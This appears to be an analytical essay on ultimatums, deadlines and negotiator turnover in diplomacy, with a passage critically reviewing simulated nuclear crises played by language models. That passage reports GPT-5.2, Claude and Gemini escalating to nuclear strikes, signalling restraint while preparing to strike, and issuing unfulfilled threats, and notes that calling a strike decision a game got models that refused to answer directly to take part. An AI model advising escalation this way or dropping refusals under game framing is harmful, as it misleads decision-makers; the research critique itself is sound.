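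Iran had trouble knowing what would satisfy Washington. In April Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested that Iran might keep enriching uranium to a low level, then said the next day that it had to eliminate enrichment. Iran insisted on its right to enrich on its own soil. Journalists reported that a later American proposal, passed on by Oman, would have allowed limited enrichment until a regional consortium took over. This might have become a private compromise, but Trump was meanwhile saying in public that he would allow no enrichment.

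Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the planned sixth meeting. Trump wrote that he had given Iran 60 days and that this was day 61. On 19 June he said he would decide within two weeks whether to join the attack, and two days later American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

Israel had its own reasons for choosing that moment, so the end of the 60 days may have been more a justification for the attack than a cause of it. The bombing within the two-week period probably does more damage to later talks. Pauly's dilemma depends on whether a target believes cooperation will keep it safe. A government that has seen an attack before a stated period ran out has less reason to believe that, and more reason to use the time to hide or protect whatever the other side might bomb.

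The length of the deadline didn't decide these outcomes, since a deadline of about a day ended in a deal and a two-month deadline ended in bombing. The 1962 demand was easier to accept because it was limited and came with something in return. But the danger of nuclear war also gave both leaders an unusually strong reason to settle, and three famous crises aren't enough to separate these explanations.

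### Why failure rates don't measure the harm

Leaders choose when to issue ultimatums, and they may save them for disputes that are already going badly and would often end in war anyway. Suppose that 50 mild disputes each have a 5% chance of war and 50 serious ones each have a 30% chance. Suppose also that leaders issue ultimatums in 10 of the mild disputes and 40 of the serious ones, and that the ultimatums don't affect the chance of war. On average, 25% of the disputes with ultimatums will still end in war, compared with only 10% of those without.

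The bias can also run the other way. Suppose leaders issue ultimatums mainly when they expect the target to give in, and so issue them in 40 of the mild disputes and 10 of the serious ones. If the ultimatums had no effect, war would follow 10% of them and 25% of the other disputes. If each ultimatum instead raised the risk of war by 15 percentage points, the rate would be 25% in both groups. The nearly equal rates that Fey and Kenkel found could therefore hide a harmful effect, or a helpful one if leaders mostly reserve ultimatums for the worst disputes. Fey and Kenkel adjust for some differences between crises, but nobody can adjust for what leaders privately expected.

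The collection of crises they used also weakens their comparison. Sechser notes that it includes an episode only if there was limited time to respond and a heightened chance of fighting, so the 344 crises without an ultimatum also involved time pressure. The comparison therefore shows little about whether a deadline is worse than none, and it may omit ultimatums that worked so quickly that no crisis developed.

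Sechser tried to include immediate successes, but threats made in private are hard to find. More than 90% of his cases appear in news reports from the time. If 60 of 100 threats succeed, but half of those successes leave no record, a researcher will find 70 threats and a success rate of 43%. The missing cases may also be the most useful ones for diplomats, because a target can give in more easily when nobody else knows about the demand.

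Missing cases could also explain part of the poor record of strong states. If weaker neighbours usually give a powerful state what it wants before it threatens them, its threats go mostly to the stubborn ones. The failure rates alone therefore can't confirm Sechser's account of reputation, though it may still be right.

Similar doubts apply to the peace talks Pinfari studied. Mediators often set deadlines because talks are stuck, whereas parties who want peace may not need a deadline and may keep their agreements for the same reason. Deadlines whose timing is unrelated to the dispute, such as elections on dates fixed by law, would provide better evidence. Fourteen of the 68 rounds of talks took place with an election approaching, which is too few to settle the question, especially since some governments can choose when to hold the vote.

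## What happens when negotiators change

An election can change who is negotiating as well as how long they have. So can a death, a promotion or a government's decision to replace an envoy it thinks is making no progress. These changes look alike in the news, but some alter much more of a government's position than others.

When a foreign ministry rotates its ambassadors, the new envoy usually keeps the old instructions. A government can also keep its envoy and change what he may accept, as Washington seems to have done with Steve Witkoff in the 2025 talks with Iran. A new government often changes both the envoy and the instructions, and it may want something different from the talks. Most research is about new leaders, so it is only indirect evidence about new envoys.

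### What a newcomer brings and loses

Departing negotiators take private understandings with them. In the 1960s Peru claimed the sea up to 200 miles from its coast, while the US recognised a limit of three miles. Malis (2021), in *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy*, recounts how the American ambassador, Johnny Jones, kept the dispute from becoming a crisis. The Peruvians mostly ignored American fishing boats, and when they detained one, someone from the embassy visited the port and settled the matter quietly. Neither government had given up its legal position, so a new ambassador who didn't know about the arrangement could have wrecked it without breaking any agreement. The planned US–China channel for AI incidents may depend on similar understandings between Bessent and He Lifeng until the two governments write down how it works.

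A new negotiator can also make agreement easier by dropping positions that the predecessor couldn't. The seller in Calabuig and colleagues' model was bound by the offers he had refused, but a successor who never refused them has less to explain. This helps only if the position was the predecessor's own, because a new negotiator with the same instructions will have to defend the same refusal.

### The turnover trap

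New leaders have a particular reason to look tough. *The Turnover Trap* (Wolford 2007) models crises in which a state's successive leaders differ in resolve and only the leader knows his own. A rival wants to find out whether a new leader will back down, and the new leader wants to avoid a reputation for backing down.

A small example shows how this leads to confrontations that neither side wants. Suppose a rival gains 10 if a new leader gives in to a demand and loses 10 if the leader resists. The rival thinks there is an 80% chance that the leader is irresolute. If irresolute leaders always gave in, making the demand would be worth 6 to the rival on average. But giving in invites more demands, so some irresolute leaders will bluff by resisting. If one in four does, the chance of resistance rises from 20%, the share of leaders who are really resolute, to 40%. The demand is still worth 2 on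 average, so the rival makes it.

Once a leader has resisted, the rival has to put the chance that he was bluffing at only 50%, so it would gain nothing on average by making another demand. The danger should therefore be greatest early in a leader's tenure and fade as the two sides learn about each other.

Wu and Wolford (2018), in *Leaders, States, and Reputations*, found that when states could reasonably expect to clash again, their disputes were initially more likely to escalate to the use of force after a change of leader. The probability then declined. The same was true after a change of regime.

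Some changes of leader seem to be much more dangerous than others. *Same as the Old Boss* (2021), by Cathy Xuanxuan Wu, Amanda Licht and Wolford, examined rival states from 1918 to 2007 and found the decline only for democratic leaders with no ties to their predecessor's supporters and for autocrats who inherited their predecessor's supporters. In Binghamton University's *Turnover test*, Licht explains that rivals already have a good idea of what a democratic successor from the same party will do. An autocrat who has just seized power violently may be too busy at home to fight abroad, and may not last long enough to be worth testing.

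The decline is confined to the two groups of leaders that the theory picked out in advance, which is hard to explain by turnover alone. Leaders who get into bad fights may lose office early, leaving more cautious ones to serve longer, and that could explain a decline across all leaders without any learning. Researchers also don't find effects of turnover everywhere they look. Mehrl (2025), in *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*, tested whether changes of leader affect countries' arms orders and found no support for his hypothesis with any of his measures.

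By this reasoning, the US–China relationship was not in a turnover trap in late 2026, because Trump and Xi had dealt with each other on and off since 2017. The risk would return if the other party won the American presidency, or if Xi were replaced by someone chosen from within his own circle. But the research is about military disputes, and nobody has shown that it also applies to a quarrel over chip licences.

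Leaders can also react to a change before it happens. Wolford (2012), in *Incumbents, successors, and crisis bargaining*, models successors who can renegotiate whatever they inherit, which makes a deal with a departing leader less valuable and creates a commitment problem even without a shift in power. An expected change can also encourage peace. The American broadcaster PRI (2021) describes an argument by the political scientist Robert Schub that a state facing a hostile government may prefer to wait if a friendlier leader might soon take over. The state has to keep paying for its defences in the meantime, but they will still be useful if war comes later.

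### Whether reputations outlast leaders

If foreign governments judged only the individual leader, a new leader would not inherit a predecessor's reputation. *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, by Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, reports two survey experiments on whether people attach a reputation for resolve to the leader or to the country.

In the first experiment, 1,804 Americans recruited online read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. Some read that A had backed down in earlier crises, and others that it had stood firm. The descriptions also differed in whether A had changed its leader since then, and whether the leader had complete control over foreign policy or very little. Participants then estimated how likely A was to stand firm this time. A second experiment used a detailed description of a confrontation between the US and Iran, with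 Iran's resolve in question.

| Effect on the estimated chance of standing firm, in percentage points | Countries A and B | US and Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Having stood firm before instead of backing down | 45 | 34 |
| Extra effect if the same leader is in office and has little control | 16 | 5 |
| Extra effect if the same leader is in office and has complete control | 24 | 11 |

Most of the effect of A's reputation remained after a change of leader. In the first experiment, when the leader had complete control, A's past behaviour moved estimates by 51 points if that leader had also handled the earlier crises, and by 28 points, more than half as much, if someone else had. Personal effects were smaller in the Iran scenario, which suggests that people rely less on what an individual did when they already have views about the country.

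*Reputation for Resolve*, a book by the political scientist Danielle Lupton, puts more weight on individuals and argues that new leaders build reputations separate from those of their predecessors and their states. The experiments are compatible with this, because personal reputations mattered more when a leader had more influence. But the participants were members of the public who read a tidy account of what had happened, while officials often disagree about whether a past retreat was weakness or good sense. The experiments also measured only whether participants expected a state to stand firm. A government considering a deal on AI would care at least as much about whether the other side keeps its promises, and a reputation for that might depend more on the individual leader than a reputation for standing firm does, or less.

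### When an ambassador leaves

Few studies examine replaced diplomats, and even fewer examine negotiators replaced during talks. One reason is that governments often replace a negotiator because the talks are already failing. The newcomer may then be blamed for a collapse that was coming anyway, or credited with a recovery that came only because the talks were already at their lowest point. Research on leaders has the same problem. According to PoliSciData's summary of a 2012 study by Alejandro Quiroz Flores, claims that new leaders shorten wars have to account for the war's effect on who stays in office.

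A government may withdraw an ambassador in protest before a dispute, which makes turnover look more dangerous than it is, or keep one in place because a crisis is coming, which makes turnover look safer than it is. The US State Department normally moves its ambassadors after three years, whatever is happening in the country, so Malis avoided much of this problem by using an ambassador's arrival three years earlier to predict a change now. Such an arrival raised the chance of a change by about 25 percentage points, and a dispute is unlikely to have influenced an appointment made three years before it.

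In the raw figures for 1960 to 2010, the US entered a military dispute with a country in 1.0% of years without a change of ambassador and 1.9% of years with one. These disputes include threats and displays of force as well as fighting. Using only the changes explained by the rotation of ambassadors, Malis estimates that turnover raises the risk by 2.2 percentage points, though the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 4 points. American exports to the country also fell by about 10%.

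Malis's explanation is that ambassadors care more than anyone else in the US government about good relations with the country where they serve. After an attack on an American warship in Yemen in 2000, for example, Ambassador Barbara Bodine kept the FBI's lead investigator out of the country because she thought his methods endangered the relationship. A temporary replacement could legally have done the same, but Malis doubts that one would have.

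This comes closest to isolating the effect of changing the person but not the mandate. But a year of turnover in his data includes the outgoing ambassador's last months, the new ambassador's first months and usually a gap between them, typically about 100 days. The gap may cause most of the harm, in which case a prompt handover would prevent much of it. Ambassadors also matter less in talks that a president handles personally. Malis and Thrall argue in *Diplomatic Capacity and International Cooperation* (2025) that diplomats have more freedom when domestic politics takes up their leaders' attention.

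### Baruch and the bomb

The best-known case for blaming a new negotiator comes from the first attempt to control nuclear weapons. In December 1945 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, persuaded the Soviet Union to support a UN commission on atomic energy. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that Moscow agreed on the condition that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters. Moscow wanted this because it had a veto in the Security Council, while most members of the General Assembly were closer to Washington.

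Byrnes then asked Dean Acheson, his under secretary, to work out an American policy. Acheson's committee relied on a group of consultants that included David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, and Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. The consultants proposed an international authority with a worldwide monopoly over the materials and plants needed for atomic weapons. Because only the authority could run such plants, any plant run by a country would be a warning. They left penalties out of the plan because they didn't want to suggest that they distrusted the Soviet Union.

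Acheson sent Byrnes this plan, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, on 17 March 1946. That same day, President Harry Truman asked Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to lead the negotiations at the UN. Baruch worried that the report, now public, would constrain him. After a long argument, he accepted most of it but insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, which no state could veto. He wanted a simple majority to decide on penalties, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

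Baruch took over from the people who had drafted the plan, and Truman approved his additions to it, so the mandate partly changed along with the person. No American had yet begun negotiating the plan with Moscow, so the handover could not disrupt any private understandings between negotiators. The case therefore can't show what happens when an envoy leaves in the middle of talks.

Baruch presented the plan on 14 June. The N.Z. Press Association's *Control of Atomic Energy* reported at the time that the US would give up the bomb only after adequate controls were in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons and only then discuss how to check compliance. He also refused to weaken the veto. Each side wanted the other to take the risky step first, and no change of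 negotiator would have solved that commitment problem.

For months neither side moved. In *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946), Gromyko informed Moscow that the commission had decided on 13 November to report to the Security Council by the end of the year. Baruch used the reporting deadline to press for a decision on the plan itself. Time magazine reported that he wanted an immediate "showdown vote", found most of the commission's twelve members against him and made his first concession after months of inflexibility. The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved by U.N. Commission* (1946) reports that on 20 December the commission approved the plan in principle and Gromyko withdrew from the discussion.

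At one of the last meetings, Poland suggested ways to reach unanimity. The Australian Delegation to the United Nations regarded this as stalling, and the Americans pressed for a vote after lunch. The New York Herald Tribune, in an account reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, reported that the commission adopted the report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Baruch left his post five days later, and Truman praised the vote as evidence of Baruch's skill. But the plan still needed Soviet consent, which the vote did nothing to obtain, and discussion continued into 1948 without result.

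The case against Baruch is that he turned a proposal about ownership and inspection into a fight over the veto, the Soviet Union's main protection in an organisation where it was outnumbered. He got little in return, because punishing a great power for building bombs would have meant war with or without a legal veto. His insistence on a yes-or-no vote also left Moscow to either give in or refuse in public.

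The counterargument is that Moscow would have refused the Acheson–Lilienthal version too, because it would still have put foreigners in charge of nuclear plants on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union was already racing to build its own bomb. The Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside". Sobolev said this in October, four months after Baruch's speech, so the speech could have hardened Soviet views by then. But the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* concludes from Soviet documents that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

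The reply is more convincing. Baruch probably made the talks more hostile and cut short what the two sides might have learned from each other, but it is hard to identify a deal they would have reached without him.

### Gorbachev and the 1987 treaty

Four decades later, as Soviet foreign minister, Gromyko was still arguing with the Americans about nuclear weapons, this time intermediate-range missiles in Europe. In 1979 NATO had announced it would station new American missiles there from 1983 unless talks made them unnecessary. Negotiations began in Geneva in 1981. The following summer the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods, but both their governments rejected it. Good relations between the negotiators weren't enough without a mandate for the deal they had made. When the American missiles began to arrive in November 1983,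 the Soviet delegation walked out.

Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and replaced Gromyko that July. He gave up the Soviet demand to count British and French missiles, and he accepted inspections on Soviet territory. Like his predecessors, he insisted that any deal on these missiles depended on limits to American missile defences. He held to this at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 but dropped it the following February. In December 1987 he and President Ronald Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the US 846.

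Gorbachev was an autocrat who inherited his predecessor's regime, the kind of leader Wu, Licht and Wolford would expect to be dangerous. Their finding is about averages, so one exception doesn't refute it, but his case shows that a leader in that position can also use his freedom to make concessions.

It is harder to say how much of the treaty was due to Gorbachev. The two governments had agreed in January 1985, before he took office, to resume talks. Supporters of firmness point out that the new American missiles gave Moscow a reason to bargain and that the Soviet economy was struggling under the cost of the arms race. But the missiles had been arriving for more than a year before Gorbachev took over, and the economic trouble had begun even earlier, and neither had produced similar concessions.

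The Soviet Union also changed leaders three times in under two and a half years, as Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko each died in office. Because their deaths set the timing, the changes were not a response to how the negotiations were going, which removes part of the usual confound. Neither Andropov nor Chernenko made a comparable opening, so a new leader was evidently not enough. However, the party leadership chose Gorbachev, and if it did so partly because it already wanted a change of course, his appointment was a result of the policy shift as well as a cause.

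## Simulated crises played by people and by language models

Researchers can rerun a simulated crisis as often as they like, whereas they can't rerun the 1980s with a different Soviet leader to see how much of the missile treaty was due to Gorbachev. Players in a simulation can also retaliate, which the students in the bargaining experiments could not. But the designers of a simulation write its rules, and the results may reflect those rules more than how governments would behave.

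### Payne's nuclear crisis game

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, assigned the roles of two rival nuclear leaders to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

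The two invented states loosely resemble the US and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has better nuclear forces and the other has a larger army. Each turn, both models choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave every action a number, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions. Returning to pre-crisis positions is 0, a first tactical nuclear strike is 450, a threat to destroy cities is 850 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000.

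Each turn has three phases. In the reflection phase, a model assesses the situation, how far it can trust its rival's statements and how well each side predicts the other. In the forecast phase, it predicts the rival's next action and says how confident it is. In the decision phase, it announces what it intends to do and then chooses an action. The announcement, or signal, doesn't have to match the action, so a model can promise restraint and launch a strike. Each model decides before seeing the other's choice, and both see the signals and actions afterwards.

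Payne also added accidents. When a model chooses an action at the nuclear level, which includes threats, the game has a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps higher. Only that model learns that the escalation was accidental.

The side that takes the more extreme action generally gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game outright. In nine games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns. The other twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and if nobody had won by then, the side with more territory won.

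### GPT-5.2 with and without a deadline

The table leaves each model's games against itself out of the wins. The averages use Payne's scale of actions.

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

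With a deadline, GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% to 75%, while Claude's fell from 100% to 33%. The median score for GPT-5.2's most extreme action in each game rose from 175 without a deadline, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900 with one, which is beyond a threat to destroy cities. Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the limit, and the rest ended well before it.

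GPT-5.2's written reasoning suggests that it changed because of the deadline. In one scenario, whichever side held more territory after 15 turns won an entire mining concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

GPT-5.2's restraint earlier in a crisis was a poor guide to what it would do at the end, and its opponents were slow to anticipate the change. In another game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve might be cracking, because GPT-5.2 hadn't followed through on a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

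King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) calls this change "the deadline effect", a term that bargaining researchers use for last-minute agreements. The change in Payne's game is a different effect, because players could surrender or win but could not end a crisis with a settlement that both sides accepted. The study can therefore show a deadline leading to escalation, but it can't show whether deadlines help to close a deal.

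The averages in the table also show that the change was mostly in GPT-5.2. Claude and Gemini were about as aggressive with a deadline as without one. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 became about as aggressive as the other two. Claude probably won less often with a deadline mainly because GPT-5.2, which it beat without one, had become more aggressive.

### Did the deadline cause the change?

Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they appeared in. The open-ended scenarios concerned a state's credibility with its allies or a contest between a rising power and a declining one. Some of the deadline scenarios came much closer to telling the models to use nuclear weapons. One included the line "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate." In another, defeat meant prison or execution for the country's leaders, and "all options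 must be considered". A model might escalate after reading this even if it had unlimited time.

He answers that each model behaved consistently across scenarios. His best evidence is the mining scenario, which had a deadline but no threat to national survival. GPT-5.2's most extreme actions there ranged from 450 to 725, while in open-ended games it never went above 450. But the mining scenario also gave the whole prize to one side, which may have raised the pressure by itself.

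In an appendix, Payne writes that GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when the game didn't enforce the deadline. This is close to the right test, which would keep the story the same and remove only the time limit. However, he gives no figures for those rounds, and none of his nine open-ended games uses that scenario.

The sample is also very small. Based on the win counts, a change at least as large as GPT-5.2's would happen by chance about 6% of the time if deadlines made no difference to who won. The figure for Claude is the same, but it isn't independent evidence, because three of Claude's four losses under a deadline were to GPT-5.2.

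GPT-5.2 also faced different opponents in the two groups. Claude, the strongest player in open-ended games, was its opponent in three of its four open-ended games against other models, but in only three of its eight deadline games. This difference can't explain the whole change, since GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended games to Claude and won all three with a deadline. But GPT-5.2's only game against itself was open-ended, lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Counting both sides of that game makes GPT-5.2 look more restrained without a deadline.

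One of Payne's footnotes casts some doubt on the win count. It lists Claude as the winner of a deadline game against GPT-5.2, but his tables show GPT-5.2 winning every deadline game between the two. If the footnote is right, GPT-5.2 won five of its eight deadline games and Claude won three of its six.

Even if the deadline effect is real, it might not carry over to governments, because the game ends after the last turn. A player who launches a nuclear strike on that turn faces no retaliation, lost allies or fallout. Governments would face those consequences, so GPT-5.2's reasoning on turn 15 may make sense under the game's rules but be a poor guide to policy.

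### Accidents, threats and unused concessions

Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of several tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule escalated each choice to all-out war.

Payne's paper contradicts itself about whether GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. Payne writes in four footnotes that it did, but in the main text and other footnotes that accidents took it there. The second account is more believable because it gives the original choices, 950 and 725, which are both within three steps of 1,000. In *Shall we play a game?*, his summary for general readers, Payne (2026) also says that strategic bombing happened deliberately only once.

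These accidents resemble Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, but Payne set the odds himself. With a 10% chance of an accident each time, a player who takes ten actions at the nuclear level has about a 65% chance of at least one. Halving the accident rate would lower that to about 40%. The number of accidental wars therefore depends on the rate Payne chose and is not evidence of how often real governments lose control.

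Payne also writes that all three cases happened near a deadline, but two of them came on turns 4 and 5 of a 15-turn scenario. Players in that scenario were instructed to strike first, which is a more obvious explanation than the deadline.

When accidents happened, no model told its rival that the escalation was unintended, although the game prompted the models to consider doing so. The rivals misread the accidents as deliberate, much as states misread each other in Jervis's spiral model.

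No model ever chose one of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest option any of them chose was returning to pre-crisis positions, which made up only 7% of their roughly 650 choices. Payne suggests that training may have made conceding harder for the models than escalating, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

Part of this result has a simpler explanation in the game's rules. Conceding usually meant losing territory, and a player received nothing in return, so Payne's players couldn't make a trade like the one Kennedy offered Khrushchev in 1962. Still, it is striking that no losing model, even in a 40-turn game, ever tried a small gesture to see how the other side would respond.

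The models also made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the rival de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them. Payne concludes that threats more often provoked escalation than compliance, but his figures don't quite show this, because the other 73% includes rivals who carried on as before. He also doesn't say how often rivals de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, so the threats may have helped, done harm or made no difference. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, so the result may mostly reflect how opponents treated one model that often failed to act on its words.

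### Earlier and later tests of language models

Payne's study followed two from 2024. In one, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations in war games. Most of the models escalated, some entered arms races and, in rare cases, the games ended with the use of nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) that this escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

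Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. Payne's study had no human players for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules of the game.

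In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (an American think tank) and Scale AI published the largest of these tests. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, what a state should do in 151 invented situations. In the 76 about escalation, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. Each model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in between 8% and 23% of its answers. Google's Gemini recommended a nuclear attack most often, but in only 1.9% of its answers, and it recommended no escalation in 58%.

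This looks very different from Payne's report that 95% of his games saw tactical nuclear use. Part of the difference comes from how nuclear use is counted. If both players used nuclear weapons in 2% of their decisions, and decisions were independent, about 45% of games with 30 decisions would include at least one strike. Payne also counts everything at 450 or above as nuclear use, including threats to destroy cities. But his models were probably more aggressive too, because they were responding to a rival under rules that rewarded going further than the rival did.

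The same model also often gives different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers were the same for only 43% of the escalation questions. Payne ran most of his matchups only once in each scenario, so another run could have gone differently.

In some situations, Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear options more often. This makes it more plausible that some of the effect Payne attributes to time pressure came from the wording of his deadline scenarios.

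*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varies only the language of the instructions. Nine models play a nuclear-armed state against one without nuclear weapons, and earlier choices can't affect the decision the study compares. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a strike, but all nine took part when the strike was a move in an academic game. So calling a decision a game may itself make models more willing to recommend force.

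These two studies show that small changes in wording can alter a model's choices, which is a good reason to test the deadline alone. Neither study varied a deadline, so they don't settle whether Payne's main result is right.

### Intelligence Rising

People have also played through crises over AI. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that began at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge, teams represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's organisers learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

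A game usually has 8 to 12 players and lasts four or five hours. Each turn covers about two years. The teams negotiate, then each chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its research effort. A team can keep either decision secret. All teams commit before a facilitator works out the results, often with dice. Research leads towards "radically transformative AI", meaning systems that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys such a system rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

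In many games, the two governments held a final round of talks just before one side was ready to deploy. They usually failed to agree on terms. When they did draft an agreement in a hurry, someone often broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or fighting. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing, which is broadly consistent with the commitment problem. No team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

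Games went better when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict ways to check compliance. This fits Pinfari's finding that agreements in complicated peace talks lasted longer when negotiators faced little time pressure. But teams that trusted each other from the start may have been more likely to begin early and to keep their promises, so the games can't show that starting earlier caused the better results.

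American elections disrupted the games too. The organisers saw trust and agreements suffer when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, and they found Chinese teams more consistent. Most of the players were young, well educated and from Europe or North America, so their portrayal of a Republican president or a Chinese leader may reflect how such people see those leaders more than what the leaders would do. The organisers admit that even American players had trouble switching between presidents of different parties.

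Much of the evidence also comes from the organisers' memory. Three facilitators, who had helped design the game, ran the sessions and then wrote down the patterns they remembered. They had completed a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. They say that final negotiations "usually" failed but don't give a count, so the failure rate could be 60% or 95%. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, so there is little evidence for the claim that players often broke such agreements.

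Some of the rules may have encouraged those outcomes. After an agreement, a facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it wanted to comply or cheat, which reminded every team that cheating was possible. The designers had AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, and had companies race ahead unless governments acted. Players in the last round also knew that the session was nearly over, so, like GPT-5.2 on its final turn, they could break a promise without facing the other side afterward.

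### Advisers, pathways and odds

These games are most directly relevant to language models that advise people. A ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only in Payne's open-ended crises would have thought it cautious, and might then have relied on it in a crisis with a deadline. For that ministry, it matters little whether the time limit or the higher stakes made the model more aggressive, because a real crisis could easily have both. A few games are enough to show that a model can behave this way, though not how often it would. Payne expected newer versions to replace his three models soon, so a ministry would have to repeat the test on whichever model it used.

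Games played by people can show that a route to disaster is plausible. If informed players repeatedly decide to attack a rival's AI project before it is finished, planners should take that possibility seriously. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which describes an early version of Intelligence Rising, goes further and says that role-play has a good record of forecasting in other fields. Role-play has no such record yet for rivalry over advanced AI, because the events in the game haven't happened.

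It is less clear that the games support theories about how states behave. Payne found that his models reasoned like Schelling and Jervis, but the models' training data very probably included the writings of both men and their followers. In his scenarios about rising and declining powers, he counts talk of a closing window of opportunity as evidence for power transition theory, which predicts that shifts in power lead to conflict. Yet Claude wrote in its reasoning that, according to its instructions, the opportunity might not come again, and a model repeating its instructions isn't independent evidence for a theory.

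We cannot tell from these games how likely war is between real states. Payne points out that the historical record is limited too, since we have only seen crises between great powers that ended without nuclear use, and the taboo against it may be weaker than it looks. His caution about the history is fair, but his models faced no real losses, and the frequency of nuclear use in his games would change if he changed the scoring. We would learn more if experienced officials played one of his scenarios with and without a time limit, under rules that let them sign a settlement.

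## Deadlines in actual AI negotiations, 2024 to 2026

The US and China opened official talks on the risks of AI in 2024 and again in 2026, but set no date either time for agreeing on anything of substance. Their real deadlines have concerned tariffs, chips and minerals. The UN talks on autonomous weapons did have a target date, but no state faced a penalty for missing it. So no negotiation over AI risk has had a known date on which both sides stood to lose something. The nearest evidence comes from the US-China bargaining over chips and minerals, which was handled in 2026 by the same people as the AI talks.

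### One meeting in Geneva

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to start talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second meeting, which never took place.

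On the day of the talks, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese goods, including 100% on electric cars and 50% on semiconductors. Nobody walked out over them. The tariffs may still have discouraged further talks, but the lack of a date for the next meeting is enough to explain why they lapsed, because two busy governments can let such talks drop without either deciding to end them.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. About two weeks later, Washington widened its chip controls, and China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, which observers widely saw as retaliation, according to VOA (2026). The nuclear agreement did not restrain the dispute over chips, but neither government withdrew from the agreement because of the dispute.

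When Biden's officials left in January 2025, the two sides had gone eight months without a second meeting. The new administration did not revive the Geneva format, but since the talks had already stopped, the handover can explain at most why nobody restarted them.

### The dated threat of autumn 2025

The episode closest to an ultimatum came in October 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had met in Madrid in mid-September, and that summer's tariff pause was still in force.

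| Date in 2025 | Move |
|---|---|
| 29 September | The US extends its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it (the affiliates rule) |
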